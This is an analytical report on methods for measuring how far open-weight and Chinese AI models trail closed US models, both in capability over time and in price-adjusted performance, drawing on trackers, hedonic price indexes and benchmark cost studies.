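The longest lag on the tracker is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3, which came out in December 2024 and which the tracker matches with Claude 3 Opus. On the ECI, the same rule gives a lag of only 3.4 months. DeepSeek V3 scored 132.3 in Epoch AI's October 2025 data, and the first closed models to reach that level were o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024.

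A likely reason is that version 4.1 consists of tests that were hard in 2026. Older models score near the bottom on such tests, so chance has a large effect on their order. yaroslavvb warns about this for models from 2023. The tracker also leaves out Solar Mini because the index ranked it above stronger open models, which would have made it the best open model in early 2024. The DeepSeek V3 result suggests that the problem extends to models from late 2024. Date matching needs tests that can put models in the right order, even if the distances between them are wrong.

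Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index on 27 October 2026, alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index, and describes it as tracking model capability over time on one continuous scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index to match dates because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. Each lag below is the time from the first closed model that equalled or exceeded an open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public.

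| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Raschka also calculated the lags on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, with a score of 337, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had grown by 29 days since November because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

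A day later, EconoTimes reported the same 93 days as the time Kimi K3.1 Pro took to reach a US model's level. That confuses the lag on 3 December with the time needed to catch up. Kimi took 64 days to catch up, counting to the day Moonshot posted the weights, or 52, counting to the day Moonshot first offered the model through its app. The confusion hardly matters for Ergo, because Amazon had released the weights only two days before.

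The same distinction makes it hard to compare trackers with Epoch AI's daily average. If a follower's best model is R days behind at release and the next one arrives P days later, the lag climbs from R to R + P in between, so

average lag = R + P/2

If the lag at release, R, is 64 days and we assume a hypothetical wait of 120 days, the average lag is 124 days, nearly twice the lag at release. A list of lags at release will therefore make the follower look closer to the leader than a daily average of the same data would.

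### Fixed thresholds and lucky scores

An evaluator without a capability index can measure lags on individual benchmarks by setting thresholds, such as every five percentage points. The lag is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. WeirdML's creators used this method to compare private and public benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days. Raschka found the same lag for DeepSeek-R1 on the Progress Index.

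If one pair of models accounts for several thresholds on a benchmark, counting every threshold would give that pair too much weight. The evaluator also has to decide what to do if nobody tested an important model that would probably have crossed a threshold earlier. Changing the scale affects which thresholds are evenly spaced, and so how much each part of the scale contributes to the average lag, but the lag at any given threshold stays the same.

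The first score to cross a threshold also tends to be a lucky one. A model that would average 58% over many runs, with a standard error of 3 points, has about a 25% chance of reaching a 60% threshold on a single run. If the leader has four such models and the evaluator tests each once, the chance that at least one reaches the threshold is more than two thirds.

If the follower has only one similar model on the benchmark, its chance is still 25%. The leader will then usually cross first, and the evaluator will record a lag between two developers whose models are equally good. This is why the larger number of closed models on most benchmarks tends to make open models look further behind. A benchmark with many open models and few closed ones would have the opposite bias. Repeating each test reduces the bias by reducing the standard error. Combining many benchmarks also helps, since a model is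 unlikely to be lucky on all of them.

### Looking back and looking forward

All the lags so far are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Barry gives another example in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier.

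It doesn't follow that open models will match today's closed frontier on cyber in six or seven months. That would be a forward-looking lag, F, which satisfies

follower(t + F) = leader(t)

The two lags are equal if the leader and the follower improve at the same steady pace. If the follower is slower, the forward-looking lag is longer. The 130 days between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 are a forward-looking lag as of September 2024 and a backward-looking lag as of January 2025. Nobody could have measured the forward-looking lag in September 2024, because DeepSeek-R1 didn't exist yet.

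An average of recent forward-looking lags can be too short if it leaves out gaps that haven't closed yet. Suppose a follower matches half of a leader's models after four months and the other half after ten, for an average lag of seven months. If an analyst studies only the models that the leader released in the past eight months, the follower will have matched some of them after four months, but all the ten-month cases will still be open. An analyst who averages only the completed cases gets a lag of four months, and the follower seems to have sped up even though its pace hasn't changed.

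Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They keep those patients in the analysis by recording their survival times as "at least" so many months, and AI evaluators could do the same with open gaps. The WeirdML comparison took a simpler approach and dated each completed gap by when the follower closed it. In the invented example, the gaps that close in any given period then include both four-month and ten-month cases and average seven months.

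Gaps that have not yet closed cause few problems for date matching on a single day. When Kimi K2.6 came out, its lag was 5.0 months, which was also the age of Gemini 3 Pro's score, the oldest frontier score that no open model had reached. The forward-looking lag for Gemini 3 Pro would therefore be longer than 5.0 months, but it was not yet known how much longer.

### Fitted trend lines

An evaluator who wants to estimate a forward-looking lag before the gap has closed has to forecast it, usually by fitting a trend line to each group's scores. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag. Because trend lines use all the data, one lucky score or unusually timed release has less effect on the estimate. But the result depends on the scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. It also depends on the assumption that progress continues at the same pace.

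Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data on task length and estimated that open models lag by about 4.4 months. It gives doubling times of 5.5 months for closed models and 3.9 months for open ones. In 4.4 months the length of task that closed models can complete grows by a factor of

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

which is the ratio Mozilla reports between the two groups. If open models kept to their own faster pace, they would cover that distance in

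3.9 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 3.1 months

The same two trends imply a backward-looking lag of 4.4 months and a forward-looking lag of 3.1 months. They also imply that open models will catch up in about eleven months, because straight lines with different slopes eventually cross. The fit alone is weak evidence that they will, since a modest error in either doubling time would change the date substantially.

A forecast from June 2026 shows how wrong such a line can be. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On that date, the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind by Raschka's count on the Progress Index. Dborin was half joking, and also repeated the analysis on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them had stayed just under five months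 for the whole period.

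## Comparing performance per dollar

Every lag discussed so far compares what models can do, regardless of price. To measure a cost gap, an evaluator needs the difference in price between two developers' models of equal quality. Economists have estimated such differences for other products since the 1930s.

### Hedonic measurement

Andrew Court, an economist who worked for American carmakers, published a hedonic price index in 1939. Cars had changed along with their prices, so Court used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with others, to find how a car's price depended on its weight, wheelbase and horsepower. He could then estimate how the price of a car with fixed features had changed. Zvi Griliches revived the method in 1961, also for cars, and Gregory Chow applied it to computer rental prices in 1967, using features such as memory size and speed.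 In the mid-1980s the US government adopted a hedonic index for computers in its national accounts.

Official statisticians still don't use hedonic adjustment everywhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses it for television prices, but Zhu notes that the bureau doesn't use it for software in the consumer price index. The bureau's researchers built hedonic models for cloud computing in 2023, but only as something it might adopt later.

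For software, the bureau uses a matched-model index, which tracks each product's price and averages the changes. Nobody has to judge quality, because the index compares each product only with itself. But it misses improvements that come with new products. Suppose a model that scores 150 on a capability index costs $10 a task all year, and in June a rival releases a model that scores 160, also for $10 a task. Neither model's price has changed, so the price index doesn't move, although buyers can now get a better model for $10.

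Discontinued products also bias price indexes. Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, points out that goods tend to lose market value before they disappear, so the goods that remain on sale are those whose prices have held up best. In Pakes's data on personal computers, hedonic indexes fell sharply while matched-model indexes hardly moved. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018) found a similar problem with microprocessors, whose quality they measured with benchmark scores, much as AI evaluators do.

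Hedonic methods include the new products. With imputation, the statistician fits a separate price equation to each period and uses it to predict what a product from another period would have cost. If January's equation predicts that a model scoring 160 would have cost $20, the new model's price of $10 counts as a 50% fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method in its calculation for the plasma television.

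The time-dummy method instead fits one equation to all periods together:

ln(price) = a + b·capability + δₜ

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns ratios into differences, so halving a price always lowers ln(price) by 0.69. The term δₜ takes a separate value in each period t, and its change from one period to the next is the change in log price for a model of constant capability.

According to *The time-dummy approach*, an online guide for price statisticians, this method is more popular than imputation partly because it is simpler and needs less data. Its weakness is that it assumes buyers pay the same premium for capability, b, in every period. Zhu found that this premium shrank quickly for AI models. In the earliest data, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much, but in the latest data it cost only 1.9 times as much. Zhu therefore fitted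 the equation to 13 months of data at a time and joined the results.

The equation also shows where a price fall comes from:

change in δ = change in average ln(price) − b × change in average capability

From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log list price of the models in Zhu's study rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability also rose, and at the going price premium for capability, that gain was worth 0.58 a year in logs. The quality-adjusted (hedonic) price index therefore fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%, entirely because the models on sale got better. A matched-model index fell by 7% a year over the same period. Half of the hedonic index's total fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

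### What the coefficients mean

Sherwin Rosen's 1974 theory explains why b reflects what the market charges for capability, which in general is neither its value to buyers nor the cost of producing it. Each buyer chooses the product for which a little more quality would raise the price by exactly what it is worth to that buyer, and each seller chooses the product for which a little more quality would cost exactly as much to make as it would earn. The price curve joins the points where these buyers and sellers meet, but another buyer might value the same improvement much more or much less.

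Pakes's warning concerns firms with some power over their prices. Such a firm charges its cost plus a mark-up, so the price that a regression predicts for a set of features is

predicted price = expected marginal cost + expected mark-up

The mark-up depends on how much buyers want the features and on what rivals sell. A coefficient therefore reflects cost, demand and competition together, and it can change when a rival enters the market even if costs and tastes stay the same. *Exact Hedonic Price Indexes*, by Robert Feenstra, makes the related point that omitting mark-ups from the regression biases the coefficients. The shrinking premium for capability in Zhu's data could mean that capable models have become relatively cheaper to run, or that their developers have more competitors.

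A hedonic index can still be useful when its coefficients are hard to interpret, because it only needs to predict the price of a given set of features. Comparing developers this way is riskier, because the coefficient itself is the result.

### Turning a price difference into months

To compare a leader with a follower, an evaluator can add a term for the developer and replace the separate period terms with a steady trend:

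ln(price) = a + b·capability + g·developer + d·time

"Developer" is 1 for the follower and 0 for the leader, and time is in years. For two models of equal capability on the same date, everything except g cancels, so

follower's price / leader's price = e^g

If the follower charges half as much, g = ln(0.5) = −0.69. If prices at constant quality fall tenfold a year, d = −ln(10) = −2.30.

The follower's lead on cost is the time L that the leader will need to bring its price down to the follower's present level. Setting the leader's price at date t + L equal to the follower's at date t gives

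a + b·capability + d(t + L) = a + b·capability + g + d·t

L = g/d = 0.69/2.30 = 0.30 years

So the follower is about 3.6 months ahead on cost. If g is positive, L is negative and the follower is behind on cost as well. Like the conversion from ECI points to months, this calculation divides a gap by a rate, so it is just as sensitive to the rate. If prices only halved each year, the same discount would put the follower a year ahead.

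The result also depends on b whenever the two models differ in capability. Suppose the follower charges half the leader's price but its model is one standard deviation less capable. Then g = b − 0.69. Zhu's typical value of b is 0.56 or 1.00, depending on how the calculation treats errors in the capability scores. At equal quality, the follower is 12% cheaper if b is 0.56 and 36% more expensive if b is 1.00. If prices fall tenfold a year, the follower is 0.7 months ahead in the first case and 1.6 months behind in the second.

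Using a single value of g also assumes that the follower's discount is the same at every level of capability, and using a single value of d assumes that both developers' prices fall at the same pace. Studies of AI prices have used similar terms to improve a price index, not to rank developers. Zhang and colleagues included a term for open-weight models. Zhu tried a separate term for each provider, which raised the estimated yearly fall in log price from 0.50 to 0.60.

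### How fast prices fall

The popular figure of a tenfold fall in price each year comes from a 2024 analysis by the venture capital firm a16z. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

Later work covers more models and counts the tokens each model uses. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices available at the time. They regressed that cost on the model's score and the date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given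 score on five benchmarks in math, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

Hedonic studies find slower price declines. Zhang and colleagues weighted each model by its use on OpenRouter and adjusted for capability, speed, and context window (how much text a model can take in at once). Their price index fell 71% a year. The last column below shows how far ahead a follower at half the leader's price would be under each estimate.

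| Study | What it tracks | Yearly fall | Lead at half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Price per token for a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold | 3.8 to 1.2 months |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of a fixed score | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 5.2 to 3.6 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | List price per token at equal quality, weighted by use | 3.4-fold | 6.7 months |
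| Zhu | List price per token at equal quality, unweighted | 1.7-fold | 16.3 months |

One reason for the spread is that a study of the lowest cost leaves out models that are poor value, whereas an unweighted index counts every model equally. For 56 models with usage data, Zhu found that weighting by tokens sold raised the estimated yearly fall in price for 2025 from sevenfold to 22-fold. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a high level of capability, the price fell just 2.3-fold a year. Roodman and Bye measured cost per question and let each model use whichever reasoning setting was cheapest, so their estimate includes savings from using fewer tokens, which a price per token leaves out.

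The cost of a capability also falls faster when the capability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology lower its price. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. A price half the leader's is therefore equivalent to about two and a half months of falling prices for the highest range and almost 16 months for the lowest.

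Roodman and Bye's main example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, which fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and the full o3 in April, so either the model or the date is probably wrong. Measuring from April would make the fall even faster.

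Prices may not keep falling at any of these rates. Zhu's index didn't fall between January and July 2026, although its margin of error allows for a modest fall or rise. If prices at equal quality stop falling, d is zero and the conversion doesn't work, because the leader would never reach the follower's price. An evaluator who uses the conversion should at least measure the price gap and the yearly fall with the same kind of data, whether cost per question or list prices.

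### Tokens, attempts and solved tasks

Developers publish prices per token, but customers want finished work. The cost of one attempt at a task is

cost per attempt = new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

Cached input is text the service has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation, and it usually costs much less than new input. CAISI lists these prices per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the US model it chose for comparison.

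| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, a fifth as much for cached input and 23% less for output. Which model costs less depends on the job, even if both use the same number of tokens. Here are three invented jobs at those prices.

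| Job | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a long document (100,000 new tokens in, 1,000 out) | $0.177 | $0.080 |
| Answer a hard question (2,000 new tokens in, 20,000 out) | $0.073 | $0.092 |
| Long agent task (200,000 new and 9.8 million cached tokens in, 100,000 out) | $0.84 | $1.34 |

DeepSeek costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for the summary but 37% less for the agent task. Real models also differ in how many tokens they use. If DeepSeek needed twice as many tokens as GPT-5.4 mini for the agent task, it would cost more.

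Failed attempts cost money too. If a customer can recognize a correct answer and each new attempt has the same chance of success, then

cost per solved task = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

Suppose a leader's model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a follower's costs $0.50 and succeeds 25% of the time. If checking is free, a solved task costs $1.25 from the leader and $2.00 from the follower. If a person spends $2 worth of time checking each attempt, those costs rise to $3.75 and $10.00. The formula makes weak models look better than they are, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason, and then no number of attempts is enough.

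A reader called Mira made a similar point in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. Benchmark costs leave out retries, the software around the model and the person who approves the result, so Mira expects the full cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether that's right. Zhu tried to measure the quality-adjusted price per completed task, but the results were compatible with either a rise or a fall. Token counts for each model came from a single measurement in summer 2026, so the study couldn't detect changes in how many tokens a model used.

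### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini

CAISI measured the cost of whole tasks rather than tokens. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found that didn't perform significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. For each benchmark, it averaged each model's cost over the tasks that both models had solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. If prices fall tenfold each year, those differences put DeepSeek between 3.9 months ahead of GPT-5.4 mini and 1.8 months behind it.

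Counting only tasks that both models solved keeps the work equal, since both answered the same questions correctly. But like a matched-model index, it leaves out what only one side can supply, in this case the tasks that only one model solved. It also omits the cost of failed attempts. A hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks shows how much these omissions can distort a comparison between unequal models.

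| | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easier tasks | solves all, $0.50 each | solves all, $0.80 each |
| 30 harder tasks | fails all, $2.00 each | solves all, $1.50 each |
| 20 hardest tasks | fails all, $2.00 each | fails all, $2.00 each |
| Total cost | $125 | $125 |
| Cost per solved task | $2.50 | $1.56 |

The follower costs 37.5% less than the leader on the 50 tasks that both solve, but 60% more per solved task over the whole benchmark. Counting only the tasks that both solve favors the follower because it keeps the easy tasks, which don't need the leader's extra ability, and drops those on which the follower spends money but fails.

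The bias is probably smaller in CAISI's comparison, because the two models are close in ability and DeepSeek solved at least as many tasks as GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks. The bias should also vary by subject. On the OTIS-AIME math test, the models solved 97% and 90% of the problems, so both must have solved at least 87% of them. On the hacking exercises of CTF-Archive-Diamond, each model solved about 32%, so the comparison covers less than a third of that benchmark, and possibly much less. A cost advantage on the exercises both solved would be weak evidence about the rest, where at least one model failed.

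CAISI's choice of reference model is a larger limitation. By ruling out US models with much higher prices per token, CAISI may have excluded some that use fewer tokens and cost less per task. Both models also ran at their highest reasoning settings, and they might have solved many of the same tasks for less at lower ones. CAISI also left out two of its nine benchmarks. It excluded PortBench because CAISI's method couldn't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of the technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek trailed the best US model badly on both but slightly beat GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, so leaving them out doesn't obviously help either side.

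### Lag at a fixed budget

An evaluator can compare the scores available for a given budget, instead of the cost of reaching a given score. Plotting every model's score against its cost and keeping only the models that no other model beats on both gives a price–performance frontier. Gundlach and colleagues drew one for GPQA Diamond as of November 2025. Open-weight models made up most of its cheap and middle sections, while most models at the expensive end, where scores were highest, were closed. Whether open-weight developers led or trailed therefore depended on the customer's budget.

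The definition of a time lag needs only one change to reflect this. Let leader(t, M) be the best score available from the leader at date t for at most M dollars a task, and define follower(t, M) in the same way. The lag at budget M is the L that satisfies

follower(t, M) = leader(t − L, M)

Take developers A and B from the start of the report, and suppose that A also sells a small model for $1 a task.

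| | Best score for up to $20 a task | Best score for up to $1 a task |
|---|---|---|
| A, July 2025 | 60 | 40 |
| A, January 2026 | 80 | 55 |
| B, January 2026 | 62 | 62 |

At $20 per task, B is about six months behind A. At $1 per task, B is ahead, because A has never offered a model as good as B's at that price. We won't know how far ahead B is until A releases a model that scores 62 for $1.

Comparisons of the best models usually ignore budgets, so improvements from extra spending look like progress. The cost of reaching a fixed score has been falling, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest frontier models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

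To separate the two effects, Gundlach and colleagues used a regression to estimate how fast scores rose over time, then repeated it with the cost of running the benchmark included. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast with cost held constant. Dividing a score gap by that slower rate gives about twice as many months, so an evaluator who measures the gap at a fixed budget should also measure the leader's progress at a fixed budget. Rising costs explained much less of the progress in competition math and software engineering.

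A budget can also be defined as a piece of hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. That October, it estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged the frontier by about three months, so much of the longer delay for small models probably comes from having to fit in a home computer's memory. The two estimates may measure capability differently, so the difference between them is only a rough guide. A graphics card limits a model's size more than the amount of reasoning it can do, because the owner can leave it running overnight and pay only for the electricity.

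### Why list prices mislead

Most of these comparisons rely on list prices, which developers can change at any time. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and that Anthropic had also announced price cuts. If prices fall 13-fold a year, an 80% (fivefold) cut immediately moves a developer seven and a half months ahead on cost, with no change to the model. The Luna cut might also account for a factor of five in Roodman and Bye's 725-fold fall, if their figure for Luna uses the reduced price.

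Some low prices are temporary. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices rarely change after launch, but that two developers raised promotional prices once customers had adopted their models. Google did so for Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek did so for V4 Flash in August 2026. An evaluator who recorded either model's price in its first weeks would have underestimated the developer's cost of supplying it.

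Many customers pay less than the list price. Zhu names discounts for cached text, non-urgent work, committed spending and large companies. Most of these discounts are private. One model in the study had three prices on its release day: its developer's launch offer, the standard price recorded by a price-tracking website, and resellers' prices. If a leader gives its large customers bigger discounts than a follower does, list prices exaggerate the follower's advantage.

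Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies have made large losses while building the technology, so investors may also be subsidizing part of the fall in prices. He expected the decline to look much flatter with those losses added back. A subsidized price saves customers money while it lasts, but it doesn't show that the developer can do the work more cheaply.

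Profit margins distort the comparison in the other direction by making a developer look less efficient than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' model of the market, a company with a larger market share charges a higher margin, partly because some of the buyers attracted by a price cut would come from its own other models. Leaders should therefore tend to charge higher margins than followers.

Open-weight models make this difference larger because, a16z argues, competition among their hosts has reduced margins and lowered prices. Suppose a closed model costs its developer $4 a task to run and sells for $10, while an equally capable open-weight model costs $4.50 to run and competing hosts sell it for $5. If prices and running costs both fall tenfold a year, the open-weight model is 3.6 months ahead on price but about half a month behind on running cost.

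Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to estimate how much of the fall in prices comes from better technology, assuming that companies hosting these models can't charge much above cost. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to more efficient algorithms. Prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open ones, which they take as a sign that competition was reducing closed developers' margins.

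An open-weight model also has no single price, because competing hosts charge different amounts. Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest price from any host, while Zhu used one seller for each provider. The lowest price is a fair measure of what a customer can pay. But hosting faults can lower a model's scores, so pairing the cheapest host's price with a score from the developer's own service could give a combination of price and performance that no host offers.

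## How the choice of measure changes conclusions about the race

In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at about 3%, the lowest on record. The same month, when Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index, the best open-weight model fell further behind. Experts also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. China Daily quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, as saying that China lagged by two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has lagged by two to three months since. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) quotes Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, who suspects that the gap is "actually widening".

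### Widening, steady or closing

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read CAISI's trend lines as showing a growing gap between US and Chinese models. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, used the Artificial Analysis index instead and judged that open models were staying about six months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, the WeirdML team's comparison of 17 benchmarks, suggests that the gap has grown since January 2025.

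| Source | Who is compared | Unit | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | US and China | Odds of solving a task | Lines move apart |
| Lambert, February 2026 | Closed and open | Months | Steady at about 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Closed and open | Months | Growing since January 2025 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Closed and open | Months | 4, up from 3 in October 2025 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | US and China | Percent | Down from 15 to 3 during 2026 |

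Some of the disagreement comes from Bloomberg's use of a percentage gap, which can shrink while the leader keeps the same advantage on every task. Suppose the leader's odds of solving a task are always twice the follower's. When the follower solves 60% of tasks, the leader solves 75%, so the follower is 20% behind. When the follower solves 90%, the leader solves about 95%, so the follower is only 5% behind. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) links Bloomberg's June figure to the LiveBench ranking but doesn't give a formula, so it is unclear how much of the fall in the gap comes from measuring it as a percentage.

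Percentages from different scales can't be combined into one trend. Stanford put the gap at 2.7% for March 2026, and Bloomberg put it at 9% for May. Together, these figures would show the gap more than tripling in two months, although Bloomberg's own figure fell that spring.

Bloomberg's lowest figures also came just after Chinese releases (6% in the month GLM-5.2 came out, and 3% after DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September), so they may not be typical of the months between.

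On an odds-based scale like CAISI's, straight lines that move apart imply a growing time lag as well as a growing score gap. If the leader gains a points a month and the follower gains b, the score gap grows by a − b points a month. Dividing by the leader's pace gives

growth of the lag, in months per month = 1 − b/a

A follower that improves at 80% of the leader's pace falls another 2.4 months behind each year. CAISI wrote only that the US tends to lead by roughly eight months, which can't be true at every date if the gap is growing.

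The choice of tests may explain some of the divergence. CAISI's chart uses 16 benchmarks, but CAISI ran only nine of them on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the positions of older models depend partly on tests that DeepSeek's model wasn't given. Brand and Lambert attribute the size of DeepSeek's gap to its poor results on three of the nine. In July CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a US model six months older, but by then CAISI had stopped testing abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest areas. The decrease in the estimated gap from eight months to six is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese lag shrank.

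For the 17-benchmark comparison, the starting date matters most. The gap was smallest in January 2025, so any trend that starts there is likely to rise. A trend that starts in 2023 looks different because open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, according to the earlier post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. The low point also depends on the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after 130 days, but no open model had matched o1-preview on WeirdML after 11 months.

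In July 2026, scaling01 measured Kimi K3's lag on two indexes and got very different results, though the ECI score it used was preliminary.

| | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, from the nearest US models above and below | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Lag, from fitted trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| When Chinese models overtake, if trends hold | Late 2027 | Never |

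scaling01 points out that agent work and short coding tasks made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and these are areas where Kimi K3 is strong. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded from the same model that China had caught up, as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. In a simulated attack on a company network, however, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best US models got through 28.5.

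The estimates from autumn 2026 don't show whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI's lags of six to seven months for cyber skills and furniture assembly and Raschka's 93 days for general capability cover different subjects, so comparing them can't show a change over time. The ECI is the best single series for tracking change, and Brand and Lambert note that the gap on it has stayed between roughly three and seven months since DeepSeek-R1. This fits a lag that rises and falls with each release better than it fits a steady trend in either direction.

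Slower releases could increase a developer's average lag even if its lag at each release stayed the same. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. If Moonshot stayed 64 days behind at each release, its average lag would rise from about five months to about eight, but a tracker that lists only lags at release would not show the increase.

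### A constant lag when progress speeds up

Even if the lag has been steady, the difference in what the models can do may have grown. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task that AI models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. If task length doubles every d months, a leader that is L months ahead can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the follower can. For a lag of six months,

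with a seven-month doubling time: 2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8

with a 3.6-month doubling time: 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

In early 2025, the best models could complete tasks of about an hour, and METR estimated that this length was doubling every seven months. A follower six months behind would then have managed tasks of about 33 minutes. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and a follower six months behind would manage about eight and a half hours. The lag is six months in both cases, but the difference in task length grew from under half an hour to more than 18 hours. To keep the leader's task length at 1.8 times its own, as in early 2025, the follower would have had to cut its lag to 3.1 months.

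The lag can also stay constant when AI speeds up AI research, so that each developer's pace depends on how good its models already are. If the follower retraces the leader's path six months later, it accelerates in the same way, and the lag stays at six months however large the difference in ability becomes.

In practice, the follower may take longer than the leader did to make the same progress. Epoch AI points out that companies with more computing power can run more copies of the best models to help with their research. The lag would then grow even if the ratio of computing power between the two sides stayed the same.

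### Imitation and independent ability

A follower can learn from what the leader has already done, but it loses that help once it catches up. A short lag therefore may not mean that the follower could soon take the lead, though people often read it that way.

Epoch AI says a developer with less computing power can keep up by finding better methods faster than the leaders do, copying their methods, or training on their models' outputs. Only the first can put the developer ahead, but the other two can bring it close enough to make overtaking easier.

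Copying also takes time. If a follower understood a leader's new model on the day it came out and started training at once, a three-month training run would still leave it three months behind. A developer that only imitated could stay three or four months behind for years, and its lag would look the same as that of a rival that could overtake the leader.

It is uncertain how much followers gain from distillation, which means training on the outputs of leaders' models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 62.1% after training on R1's outputs. The smallest Qwen model trained this way, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several times over, which is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. In 2025, Anthropic spent over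 ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

Chinese developers seem to value distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which show increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that unauthorized distillation is helping Chinese rivals close the gap rapidly. Anthropic competes with those rivals and was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, so it has an interest in this explanation.

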